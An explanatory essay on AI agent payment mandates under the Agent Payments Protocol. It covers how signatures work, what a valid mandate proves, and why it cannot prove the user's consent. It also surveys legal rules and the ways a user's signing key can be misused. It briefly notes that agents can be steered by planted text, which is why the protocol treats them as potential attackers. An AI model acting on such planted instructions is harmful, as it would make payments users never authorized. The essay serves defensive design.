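# What a valid signature on an AI agent mandate cannot establish

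## What a signed mandate is and what checking it proves

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that takes actions for a person, such as comparing prices, filling a shopping cart and paying. A mandate is a signed digital record of what the user allows the agent to do, and within what limits. Mandates are useful to shops and banks because an agent's order reaches the shop as a request from a program, with little evidence of what the user wanted, whereas a person buying online shows their decision by clicking the order button. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what the user wanted, and that EMVCo, which writes technical standards for payment cards, is developing a framework for sharing it.

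The signature on a mandate lets a shop or a bank check, by calculation, that nobody has altered the record since it was signed. This check is reliable but limited in what it proves. An AI agent that has received a validly signed mandate (the receiving agent) still has to decide whether to act on it, so it needs to know exactly what the check covered.

Suppose Dana wants a small camera for no more than $50. Harbor Photo, a shop she likes, sells three suitable models, but all cost more than $50 today. Her agent drafts a mandate to buy one of these three cameras, only from Harbor Photo, for at most $50 in total, within seven days. Dana approves it and turns to other things.

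The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public specification for mandates of this kind. Google wrote it, and on April 28, 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed it to the Alliance's standards work. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes the step as a transfer of ownership. The Alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, now develops the protocol. Version 0.2 is early work and still has inconsistencies. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol (a shared format for exchanging carts and orders between shops and agents), notes that version 0.2 contradicts itself on signature algorithms. One page allows only randomized schemes for the shop's signature, while another accepts any scheme if the contents are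 unpredictable enough.

Mastercard and American Express have frameworks related to AP2. Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent* with Google and gave it to the same working group. Nishant Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the standard for defining and communicating consent, and Verifiable Intent as the standard for representing that consent as evidence. In American Express' framework, which Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) covered in October, the customer confirms their identity and approves the instructions the agent has captured, and the system then issues a "Proof of Intent Token" that carries the main limits. The framework builds on a developer kit from April, in which short-lived signed records tie each step to one stored intent, according to American Express' *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions* (2026).

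### Keys, hashes, signatures and credentials

A digital signature starts with a pair of keys. The signing key is a secret number. Software computes the public key from the signing key, and anyone may have the public key. This computation takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

Before signing, software reduces the message to a hash, which is a number of fixed length. By default, AP2 uses the hash function SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. If someone changes "$50" to "$500" in Dana's mandate, the new hash bears no resemblance to the old one. No one has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so signing the hash serves the same purpose as signing the message.

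AP2's examples use a signature scheme called ECDSA, and its arithmetic is short enough to give in full. It works with points on a curve, for which mathematicians have defined a kind of addition. Everyone knows a fixed starting point G. The signing key is a secret whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, meaning G added to itself d times. To sign a message with hash z, the software picks a fresh random number k, takes r, the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes

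s = (z + r·d) / k

where all arithmetic is modulo a fixed number n, the number of points that repeated addition of G can reach. The signature is the pair (r, s). Whoever checks it knows neither d nor k. They compute the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and see whether its horizontal coordinate equals r. Since Q = dG, that point is the same as ((z + r·d)/s)G, which is kG, so a genuine signature passes. If anyone has altered the message, z is different, the sum lands on some other point and the check fails.

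To verify a signature, the checker enters the mandate's hash, the public key and the signature's two numbers into an equation. None of these values represents a person, so anyone or anything that can get a device to sign with the matching private key can produce a valid signature.

A public key does not identify its owner, so the checker also needs a certificate or credential that connects the key with somebody. An issuer, such as a bank, uses its own key to sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain customer or account. A shop that already trusts the bank's key can check the bank's signature on the statement about Dana's key, then use Dana's key to check the signature on the mandate. These checks do not show how carefully the bank identified Dana, and AP2 leaves the issuing of credentials out of its scope. In the worked example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the shop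 learns the last four digits of a card, the card network and an identification number from the credential. That is enough to connect the key with a card account, but it does not show who was holding the phone.

### The camera mandate from draft to payment

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds and buys the product. The trusted surface is the screen or app that shows the user the terms and collects approval before signing. The merchant sells the product. The credential provider manages the user's card or other means of payment and releases what the merchant needs to charge it. The merchant payment processor moves the money. One company may fill several or all of these roles.

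Dana's shopping agent first works out what she wants (AP2 doesn't cover how) and writes the terms down as structured data in two parts. One part covers the goods. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines a limit on line items, here one unit from a list of three product numbers, and a limit on merchants, here Harbor Photo. The other part covers the money, and in AP2 it holds the budget and the means of payment Dana allows. Both are open mandates, which set limits in advance and let the agent choose the transaction later. Each must also contain the agent's public key, so that another program that gets hold of the file can't use it.

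The agent then passes the draft to the trusted surface. AP2 lets most of the other roles run on a language model, but the trusted surface may not. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* lists some candidates for the surface: a deterministic part of the agent's own app, a separate wallet, the card issuer's app, a phone platform or a browser. The surface shows Dana the terms. After she approves them, the mandates are signed with a signing key and returned to the agent, which stores them.

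Three days later one of the cameras drops to $47. Harbor Photo's server sends the agent a checkout, which is a record of the item and the total signed by the shop. The agent then writes two closed mandates, which cover only this transaction. The closed checkout mandate contains the hash of the shop's signed checkout. The closed payment mandate names Harbor Photo and $47 and contains the same hash, so neither mandate can be used for a different purchase. The agent signs both with its own key, and Dana sees none of these steps.

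Next come the checks, and AP2 splits them up:

- The credential provider (and the card network, where one takes part) receives the payment mandates, open and closed. It verifies the signatures, confirms that the closed mandate belongs to the open one, and compares $47 with the $50 limit. If everything fits, it releases a payment credential.
- Harbor Photo receives that credential and the checkout mandates. Its software verifies the signatures, confirms that the hash matches the checkout it sent out, and compares the item and the shop with the limits.
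- The payment processor confirms that the payment credential is good for this checkout.

So Harbor Photo doesn't check the $50 limit, and the credential provider doesn't check that the item is a camera. A privacy rule separates the checks further, because the agent must show each checker only the parts of the open mandate which that checker needs. If a checker doesn't recognize a limit, AP2 requires it to treat the limit as failed, so an unusual condition in a mandate blocks the sale instead of being ignored. Whatever the outcome, the checkers send back signed receipts.

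Dana could also have stayed at the screen. In AP2's direct mode, the agent brings the finished checkout to the trusted surface, Dana sees one camera at $47, and her approval leads straight to closed mandates. This mode has no open mandate, and the agent has no later choice to make. AP2 says that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job.

### Whose key signed

The account so far has skated over whose key signs when Dana approves. AP2 has two main answers.

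The signing key can sit in Dana's wallet app, matched to a credential from an issuer such as her bank. The shop trusts the bank, so Dana can use one credential to send out any number of agents without the shop knowing the companies behind them. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can hold the key on its own servers. It asks Dana for approval through its trusted surface and signs when she agrees. This is simpler to set up because Dana needs no credential beforehand, but every shop has to decide which agent providers it trusts. The two arrangements can blend, because a provider may also issue credentials.

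When a provider signs a mandate, it is telling the shop that Dana agreed. UCP states this directly: "The business trusts the platform's signature implies user consent." AP2's sample of a provider-signed mandate contains no user key. The provider signs with its own key, the open mandate contains the agent's key, and the only evidence that Dana agreed is the provider's assurance that it asked her. AP2 requires the provider to keep the agent away from the signing key and to ensure that the agent can't trigger a signature without going through the trusted surface, but the shop can't tell from the mandate whether the provider has done so.

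A key in the user's wallet doesn't remove the problem, because the shop still has to take someone's word that the user consented. AP2 has the shop trust the issuer to ensure that the wallet signs only after proper consent. The shop therefore relies on the bank's word about the wallet instead of the agent company's word about its own screen. That is probably an improvement, since the bank didn't build the agent and has a smaller stake in the sale. A receiving agent can at least find out whose word it is relying on, because the mandate or the credential that comes with it names the issuer.

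### What a successful check establishes

AP2 requires deterministic code to do the checking, even where a merchant or a credential provider otherwise runs on a language model. A receiving agent therefore has no business judging a signature by looking at it. A program reports pass or fail, and a pass on Dana's mandate establishes the following:

1. **This key signed.** Something with access to the signing key that matches this public key produced the signature, and an issuer or provider that the checker trusts stands behind that key. The agent's key likewise signed the closed mandates.
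2. **These bytes are unchanged.** The terms are the ones that went into the signature, down to the last character, and the hashes tie the closed mandates to the open ones and to this checkout. "Bytes" is meant literally. Two files with the same camera and the same price have different hashes if one of them has an extra space, which is why UCP requires all parties to put the data into one standard layout before they sign or check it.
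3. **The date is within the expiry.** AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate runs for 3,600 seconds, or one hour. Dana's seven days are long by comparison, because her agent has to wait for a price.
4. **The purchase is within the encoded limits.** The product number is on the list, the quantity is one, the shop is Harbor Photo, and $47 is not more than $50.

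Barring software bugs, a receiving agent can treat all four as certain. Nobody forges ECDSA signatures by brute calculation, and comparing 47 with 50 is simple arithmetic. General worries about fraud are no reason to doubt these points.

The word "encoded" matters in the fourth because code can compare a purchase only with limits that somebody has written into a field. If Dana assumed the camera would be new, not refurbished, and the draft has no field for that, a refurbished one passes.

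The four results also don't show whether the mandate has already served its purpose, because its signature remains valid after the first use. AP2 relies mostly on the agent to track this. The agent must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, and after a success it reduces what the mandate still allows. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A receiving agent that finds Dana's mandate in its storage should look for a receipt stored with it before buying a camera, in case an earlier purchase succeeded.

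An agent might also receive a mandate from another agent. AP2 mentions this kind of handover as a possibility but leaves it out of scope. In version 0.2, an open mandate works only with the agent key written inside it. If an agent receives Dana's mandate from another agent and doesn't find its own key there, it can confirm that the signature is valid but can't use the mandate to produce a closed one that passes verification. It should stop and ask how the file reached it.

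### Consent as a duty of the trusted surface

Dana's agreement is not among the four results. AP2 makes obtaining it the job of one role, the trusted surface, which is "trusted to get informed user consent for an Intent" before it creates a mandate. The trusted surface must display the terms, obtain authorization and consent, and create the signed mandates. Everyone who later handles the mandates assumes that it did the first two, because they receive only the signed mandates.

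AP2 and UCP define eleven error messages that a checker can send back about a mandate, and none is for a user who didn't agree, or who agreed without understanding. AP2's four cover a mandate that fails verification, a limit the checker can't evaluate, an action the mandate doesn't approve, and a checker that doesn't accept mandates. UCP adds seven more, for problems such as a missing or expired mandate, an invalid signature, or a mandate that belongs to another checkout. A checker couldn't use a message about the user's agreement or understanding anyway, because the fields that AP2 defines for mandates in general hold the type of mandate, the limits and the agent's key. A surface that explained everything in detail can produce the same fields as one that briefly showed a button.

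Harbor Photo is a long way from Dana and receives only data, so something close to her has to collect her consent and pass on the fact. A fixed screen is much safer for this than the agent itself. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from steering a language model with planted text, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Keeping language models out of the consent step is a sensible response, but it protects the step from only one kind of failure. The shop still has to assume that the step took place and went well.

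The specifications are sometimes worded less carefully. UCP describes mandates as proof that the user explicitly authorized the specific checkout, and AP2's dispute rules allow verified mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user saw. Both descriptions are correct if the trusted surface worked properly, and a receiving agent should read them with that condition. The condition matters most when a single company runs the agent, the surface and the signing key, because no outsider could then notice a failure. Suppose a bug in an update from Dana's provider counts opening the approval page as approval. The provider's key would sign, the hashes would match, the date and price would be acceptable, and Harbor Photo would send Dana a camera when all she had done was open the page.

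## Why a valid signature is not yet proof of authorization

When the faulty update makes Dana's provider sign, every check passes, yet Dana has authorized nothing. Authorization in the full sense means that the user knowingly and freely permits this action and has not withdrawn the permission. To get there from "this key signed these bytes", a receiving agent has to infer five more things:

1. Dana herself used the key.
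2. The terms on her screen were the terms that went into the signature.
3. She understood what she saw.
4. She agreed freely, without threats, deception or pressure that bypassed her judgment.
5. She has not changed her mind since.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. Suppose Dana reads the draft, understands it and tells her partner she's happy with it, but leaves the room before approving it. Her partner picks up the unlocked phone and taps the button to save her the trouble. Dana wants these terms and was willing to authorize the purchase, but she hadn't yet done so.

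Now suppose Dana taps the button herself. The screen might describe all three cameras as new when one of the signed product numbers belongs to a refurbished model. Or the screen is accurate, but she mistakes the buying deadline, "within seven days", for the delivery date because she leaves on a trip next week. Or she reads everything correctly and doesn't want the purchase, but approves it because her brother, who wants the camera, threatens her. Or she understands the purchase and approves it willingly on Monday, and on Tuesday a friend gives her a better camera.

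In all five cases the signature is valid, and the checkers cannot distinguish them from the case where Dana simply wants a camera. In practice, several inferences often fail together. If a thief has the phone, for example, Dana has seen no terms and agreed to nothing. Keeping the five inferences separate is still useful because each needs its own evidence. A fingerprint check helps show who held the phone, but not whether Dana misread the deadline. Small doubts also add up, so if each inference were 99% likely given the ones before it, all five would hold only about 95% of the time.

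### Maurer's dilemma

Ueli Maurer, a cryptographer at ETH Zurich, explained why a better signature scheme can't close these gaps. In *Intrinsic Limitations of Digital Signatures and How to Cope with Them* (Maurer, 2003), he proposed a remedy called digital declarations. He developed the analysis the next year in an article, *New Approaches to Digital Evidence*, and set it out step by step in lecture slides with the same title (Maurer, 2009).

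The slides begin with a simple digital check. Alice authorizes her bank to pay $100 to the first person who presents a certain secret string of bits, c. She gives the bank y = f(c) rather than c itself, where f is a one-way function, like the one that derives a public key from a signing key. The bank pays the first person who presents a string s for which f(s) = y. It can be certain that the string is valid without knowing how the person got it.

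A digital signature extends this to any document. Alice's public key fixes a rule v(d, s), which gives 1 if s is a valid signature on document d and 0 if it isn't. In Maurer's model of the law, Alice is liable for d under three conditions: the legal system attaches liability to this kind of commitment, someone presents evidence that she committed herself to v (for instance, a paper she signed at the bank), and someone presents a string s with v(d, s) = 1. It doesn't matter when, where, how or by whom the string was made.

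Maurer argues, as a deliberate provocation, that certificates are therefore generally irrelevant as evidence in a dispute. A certificate indicates to others that the issuer holds evidence of Alice's commitment to the key, and that underlying evidence is what counts in court. In the camera example, the bank's credential for Dana's key mainly points to whatever Dana did when she accepted the key as hers.

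Lawmakers then have to choose whether the digital evidence or a willful act makes Alice liable. Maurer writes, "It cannot be both!" If the digital evidence is enough, she is liable even for documents she never saw, which can happen if her key leaked, a virus used it, the screen was ambiguous or someone issued a false certificate. If only a willful act makes her liable, the signature is one piece of evidence about that act. A court then needs to know what else to consider, how Alice could prove that she did not sign, and whether the other side should bring more than digital evidence.

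Handwritten signatures are easy to forge but still work well, which Maurer attributes to awareness. Nobody signs a contract by hand without noticing, so a court can sensibly ask a person whether she signed. The same question makes little sense for a digital signature, because Dana's phone can produce one in a fraction of a second without showing her the calculation. She can honestly testify only that she doesn't remember approving a camera.

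Digital declarations are meant to restore that awareness. A digital declaration records the user's willful act, such as in audio, an image or a video, and a person interprets it if there is a dispute. The user can demand that the other side produce it. Dana's phone might record her saying "one camera from Harbor Photo, up to fifty dollars". The proposal depends on Dana knowing whether she ever made such a recording, not on the recording being hard to fake. If she knows, she can truthfully deny a forgery and would have to lie to deny a real recording.

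Some parts of this argument have held up better than others. Cloned voices and generated video don't affect what Dana knows, but they make it much harder for a judge to decide whether to believe her or the recording. Even a genuine recording is only good evidence that Dana acted, and fair evidence of what she thought she was agreeing to. It might not show her brother standing behind the camera, and it can't show what happened on Tuesday. A provider could still keep such clips at little cost, and a receiving agent with access to one would have more evidence than the signature alone provides.

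### The quarrel over "non-repudiation"

Cryptographers and lawyers argued about this long before AI agents, under the name "non-repudiation". A record supposedly has this property if the person who signed it can't credibly deny signing it.

In *Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) explain how digital signatures improved on an older method, in which Alice and Bob share a secret and use it to compute a code for each message. With the older method, Bob can be sure that Alice wrote "Pay Bob $1,000,000", but he can't prove it to a judge because he could have computed the code himself. With a digital signature, Bob and the judge can both check Alice's message, and neither could have produced it. But within a year or so of the invention, Saltzer (1977) warned in *On Digital Signatures* that the scheme was in important ways less general than a handwritten signature.

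The trouble started when people applied "non-repudiation", a term from the mathematics of cryptography, to human signers. Alice signs through a computer, and malicious code on it can use her key without her. Requiring her fingerprint for each signature isn't a complete defense because, as Ellison and Schneier point out, the code can wait until she approves something and then sign its own message instead. Some early digital-signature laws, such as those in Utah and Washington, nevertheless made the holder of a certified key responsible for whatever the key signed, so a holder who disputed a signature had to prove that they hadn't made it. By contrast, when credit-card customers in the same period disputed a mail or telephone order, the merchant had to prove that they had placed it.

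McCullagh and Caelli (2000) argue in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* that in law a person can always dispute a handwritten signature. She can say that it is a forgery, or admit that it is hers but say that someone obtained it by fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. If she claims forgery, the party relying on the signature has to prove it genuine. The technical definition of non-repudiation would shift that burden to the signer or abolish the right to dispute the signature.

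McCullagh and Caelli also explain that paper contracts deal with the problem by having an independent adult watch the person sign. Digital systems have trusted third parties too, but a certificate issuer vouches for the key and isn't present when anyone uses it. They therefore want the law to rely on digital signatures only where the signing device has passed a demanding security evaluation that includes its source code. AP2's trusted surface descends from this idea. A well-tested device would strengthen the inferences about who used the key and what the screen showed, but it wouldn't help a user who misunderstands the terms or whose brother is threatening her.

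The term "non-repudiation" remained in use despite the criticism. *The myth of non repudiation* (2012), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, blames this on some engineers and the marketing staff of signature vendors. Some designers provided for non-repudiation with a single bit in the code of a digital signature, although setting that bit cannot establish what a person did.

### Two senses of consent

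Medical ethics has a useful distinction for what is missing here. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings that people constantly confuse.

In one sense, consent is an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorizes a procedure, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling her. She uses her right to decide and takes responsibility for the decision, rather than just going along with a suggestion. In the other sense, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a hospital's requirement for a signed form. A form can meet that requirement even if the patient understood nothing. Conversely, a mature teenager may understand an operation and authorize it, but the hospital may be unable to accept her consent because she is too young.

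A mandate records consent in the institutional sense, meaning that someone the checker trusts reports having followed AP2's procedure. As with the hospital, consent in one sense can exist without consent in the other. Dana can satisfy the procedure without authorizing anything, as she did by opening a page. She can also tell her agent out loud that she wants the $47 camera today and knows what it costs, but Harbor Photo's software will still reject the order without a mandate.

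Hospitals and shops can't run without rules for obtaining consent. Faden and Beauchamp accept such rules, but judge them by how well they secure autonomous authorization. For a receiving agent, the reliability of a mandate therefore depends on the procedure behind it, and some procedures are far better than others at producing real agreement.

### The rules of evidence in Europe

European law mostly treats a signature as evidence rather than conclusive proof. Article 25 of eIDAS, the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, bars courts from denying an electronic signature legal effect, or refusing it as evidence, merely because it is electronic or falls short of the highest grade, the qualified electronic signature. It also gives a qualified signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified signature requires a certificate from a supervised provider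 and a certified signing device.

An ordinary mandate signature benefits only from the rule on admissibility, so national law and the judge determine what it proves. Even a qualified signature carries no more legal weight than a handwritten one, which people have always been able to contest.

A mandate signed by a provider is even weaker evidence of authorization. Under eIDAS, only a natural person can be a signatory, and a company uses an electronic seal instead. Under Article 35, a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and come from the company named. So if Dana's provider signs the mandate with its own key, EU law presumes at most that the provider issued it and that nobody has altered it, not that Dana agreed to it.

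Article 72(2) of PSD2, the EU's 2015 payment directive, applies when a customer denies having authorized a payment. The bank's record that someone used the payment instrument, such as a card or banking app, is then not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the customer authorized the payment. A court may find the record convincing in a particular case, but the bank can't count on that.

The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The final compromise text, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the principle in Article 55 and strengthens it in several ways:

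- PSD2 requires the payment provider to prove that a disputed payment was authenticated. The new text requires proof that it was authorized.
- Strong customer authentication, which combines independent proofs of identity such as a phone and a fingerprint, is explicitly not necessarily sufficient to prove this.
- Before concluding that the customer authorized the payment, the provider must invite the customer to describe the events that led up to it. It may not treat silence alone as proof of authorization.

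The invitation to the customer matters most here because, under this rule, even an institution with a perfect technical record must still ask them.

Article 49 of the same text, however, forbids a customer's bank to verify the consent that the customer gave to a payment initiation service. Such a service is a company that starts payments from a customer's account at another bank. If agent providers fall into this category, the bank will have to take their word for Dana's consent, much as Harbor Photo does. "Authorised" also means less in this text than authorization in the full sense, since the Council's draft uses the term "fraudulent authorised" payments when someone posing as the bank has tricked a customer into paying.

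The regulation is not yet law. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in November 2025, as the European Parliament announced in *Payment services deal*. The Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026 by 27 votes to 0. On November 2, Berryman (2026) noted in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the second reading in Parliament, the signature and publication were still to come. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's news report on the vote, *Ue*, the regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication. PSD2 will therefore govern disputes until at least the middle of 2028.

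### The case for letting the signature decide

A serious objection to this argument is that commerce can't depend on buyers' states of mind. Harbor Photo ships parcels to strangers and can't interview them. If any buyer could undo a sale by claiming that she had misread the terms, or that a virus had used her key, honest shops would pay for dishonest denials. They would raise their prices or turn agents away.

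The law has long bound people by outward signs. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print of an order form she had signed without reading. Maurer's model allows the same for digital signatures. Alice can agree beforehand that any string that satisfies the rule will bind her, and such a promise is coherent.

It can also be efficient. Dana, not Harbor Photo, chooses her phone, provider and spending limit, so she and her provider can prevent most failures more cheaply than the shop can. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, wants to settle in advance who bears losses, possibly by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She cites as a precedent the card industry's move to chip cards, when certain counterfeit losses fell on whichever party had not adopted the new technology. This gave everyone a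 strong incentive to upgrade. Clear rules also help insurers, who can price a risk once they know who bears it.

US law already works partly this way. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, explains that if a consumer gives an agent credentials to make payments, the law on consumer transfers presumes those payments to be authorized, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. A credit-card payment counts as authorized if the agent had "apparent authority", meaning that it reasonably looked authorized to others. Credit-card customers can still dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.

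A rule about who bears losses is not evidence of what Dana wanted, even though the argument for such a rule is convincing and she too would be worse off if no signature bound anyone. The law routinely separates liability from authorization. Under the new EU text, a customer may have to bear up to €50 of a payment that everybody agrees she did not authorize, if a thief used her card. She can also claim a refund for some payments that go through the seller, even though she authorized them, if the authorization left the amount open and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected.

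Rules that let people rely on a message also tend to have exceptions for recipients with reason to doubt it. The UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, which McCullagh and Caelli criticize for being too hard on signers, lets a recipient treat a message as genuine after properly applying an agreed check. That protection ends once the supposed sender has told the recipient that the message isn't hers and the recipient has had reasonable time to react. The recipient also loses protection if the message came from someone who got access to her signing method through a relationship with her, such as an employee, and the recipient should have known it wasn't hers. So a receiving agent with good reason for doubt is in a weaker position than a shop with none, even under a rule written to favor recipients.

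Rules about who bears losses indirectly affect the strength of the evidence, because they change how carefully people behave. The overall effect isn't obvious, since customers who bear the losses should guard their keys better, but the companies running the systems then have less reason to be careful. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) compares disputes over bank payments in different countries. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. If the same happens with agent providers, holding users strictly to their mandates could make a valid mandate weaker evidence of what the user wants.

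A court decides who bears a loss after the purchase, but a receiving agent decides before it, when it can still avoid the loss by asking Dana. If anything, a rule that holds her strictly to her signature gives the agent more reason to ask, since she won't get her $47 back.

### The argument over AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Lawyers raised the question of proof as soon as agents began to make payments. In August 2025, the London law firm Linklaters asked in *Agentic payments* how a payment company can satisfy itself that the customer has authorized a payment that an AI system initiates, and what happens if the agent does something the user never contemplated when setting it up. Ashurst, another law firm, pointed to the rule in PSD2 that a payment counts as authorized only if the payer consented to it, and asked whether companies that run such agents need a license as payment initiation services.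 The answer to the licensing question could matter a good deal for Dana's bank, given the ban on verifying consent.

Addleshaw Goddard gave the most pessimistic assessment. The firm expects payment companies to find it harder to show that a customer properly authorized a transaction as agents become more autonomous. It considers strong customer authentication impossible where no customer takes part in the payment. Better fraud detection may help, but in the firm's view it doesn't solve the problem of consent. This is perhaps too pessimistic about open mandates, because a user can authenticate once, when she approves the limits, and AP2 is built around that possibility. But the firm is right that nobody authenticates when the agent picks the camera.

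Pinsent Masons would therefore split authorization in two. The first part is whether the user gave the agent a mandate to act at all, and within what limits. The second is whether each payment stayed within those limits, and the company that deploys the agent might take some responsibility for this part. The split fits AP2's open and closed mandates well and helps to locate a failure. But it takes the original limits as given, and Dana's trouble with the seven days begins with those limits.

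Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes the worry as an authorized agent producing an unauthorized outcome. Wagman gives the example of a user who asks her agent to plan a family vacation for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Each payment was authorized and each seller delivered what the agent ordered, but the family didn't get the trip they had asked for. Wagman regards signed mandates as necessary but not sufficient, because a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user correctly or acted in her interest.

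It was still unsettled in late 2026 who pays. Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on agents that exceed a customer's spending limit, and suggested that regulators might borrow from their approach to push-payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The firm also suggested that payment companies include the user's original instruction in their fraud checks. This is a practical idea because the companies could then compare the payment with that instruction as well as with the mandate's limits.

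Banks often lack this information. In November 2026, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. An enforcement attorney from New York told the panel that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

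That would give providers a good reason to build careful approval screens, but the companies now writing the technical standards are unlikely to adopt it on their own. Wagman observes that private standards work well for identity and payment flows, where everyone gains from compatibility, and badly for liability, where each company would rather someone else bear the loss.

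## Checking who or what used the signing key

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026), a security analysis of AP2, assumes that nobody can forge a signature, but treats the secrecy of signing keys as a requirement that each deployment has to meet. It lists control of the user's key among the things that an outside attacker or a dishonest operator might obtain.

Dana's genuine key can sign without her in five main ways:

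- Someone copies the key. It is only a number, so a copy on another machine works as well as the original, and Dana's phone shows nothing unusual.
- Malware on her phone triggers a signature. The key stays where it is, and the malware gets the wallet app to use it.
- Someone else has the phone and knows the passcode. This could be a thief who watched her type it, or her partner.
- A scammer has remote access. A caller who claims to work for Dana's bank persuades her to install a support app, and can then see and operate her screen.
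- The agent provider's signing service signs when it shouldn't. An intruder, a dishonest employee or a bug can cause this without touching Dana's phone.

The agent's own key can leak too. Someone who has both that key and Dana's open mandate can write closed mandates, but only to buy one of three cameras from Harbor Photo for at most $50. Someone who can use Dana's key is far more dangerous, because they can sign a new mandate with any limits.

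AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers stolen mandates, stolen payment tokens and manipulated agents, but its list of threats omits stolen user keys and infected phones. Protection against these last two has to come from phone makers, banks and agent providers. Kaushik notes that the link between a user and a key often depends on the device authenticating the user, so its strength varies with what the device can do.

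### Keys that can't leave the chip

Most recent phones and laptops have a separate chip, or an isolated part of the main one, that generates and stores keys. Apple devices use the Secure Enclave, and Windows computers use a Trusted Platform Module. Software can send the chip a hash and get a signature back, but it can't read the key. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys (key pairs that replace passwords for signing in), the private key is expected to stay hidden from everyone, including the device's owner. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a similar design for AI agents, in which a separate application keeps the key in the secure chip and the agent never holds a long-lived key.

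This protection has failed in laboratories. In the signature formula s = (z + r·d) / k, anyone who learns the random number k behind a single signature can compute the signing key as d = (s·k − z) / r. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab showed that a widely used family of security chips leaked enough information about k through electromagnetic radiation to recover the key. His attack required physical access to the device and specialized equipment, so a thief is unlikely to use it to steal a camera.

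Secure hardware therefore ensures only that whoever wants to sign with Dana's key has to go through Dana's device. The chip receives 256 bits, from which it cannot determine whether the request is for a camera or a car. It also cannot distinguish Dana's tap from one that malware simulated.

### A fingerprint or face for each signature

A wallet can set the chip to sign only after the device has matched a fingerprint or a face. In AP2's sample flows, the trusted surface authenticates the user before it signs, for example with such a check. W3C requires the check and the use of the key to happen inside the same security boundary, so that other software on the phone can't falsely report that the check succeeded.

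A fingerprint check is a real obstacle to malware that can only press buttons. It also stops a stranger who picks up the unlocked phone.

W3C points out that the check doesn't identify the user to a website. Two successful checks with one key indicate that the same "user" performed both, but that user may be several people. Some phones let more than one person enroll a fingerprint, and several people may know the PIN. If Dana's partner enrolled a fingerprint years ago so that he could change the music, he can use it to approve her mandates. A test of presence alone, such as touching a security key, establishes even less, because anyone can touch the key.

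The check also doesn't show what the person meant to approve. Ellison and Schneier warned that malware can wait for Dana to approve something of her own. A scammer on the phone can also ask her to touch the sensor "to confirm the refund". Falsified screens make this easier.

### Thieves who know the passcode

Many apps accept the passcode when the fingerprint or face check fails, so they are only as secure as the passcode. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on thieves who watched people in bars type their passcodes, then stole their iPhones and changed their Apple account passwords.

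Apple responded in January 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, it requires Face ID or Touch ID for certain actions, such as using saved passwords, and doesn't accept the passcode instead. The most sensitive changes, including those to the Apple account password, the passcode and the enrolled faces and fingerprints, also require an hour's wait and then a second face or fingerprint check.

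The delay keeps a thief in a bar from quickly enrolling his own face and signing as Dana, and it gives her an hour to mark the phone as lost. It is less useful against her partner, because under the original settings it doesn't apply at home. It also doesn't stop malware that leaves those settings unchanged.

Apple's feature mainly protects changes to the phone and the account. It does much less to protect purchases, and when it came out, a thief with the passcode could still pay with Apple Pay. Whether it protects Dana's mandates depends on her wallet app. If the app accepts the passcode instead of her face, the thief can sign a mandate straight away.

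### Signed reports on the device

A shop or bank can't see whether a key sits in secure hardware. Device attestation is meant to solve this by providing a signed report, backed by a key belonging to the hardware or platform maker. Some reports cover the type of chip that holds the key. Others cover the software, such as whether the phone started with an unmodified operating system and whether the app that made the request is genuine.

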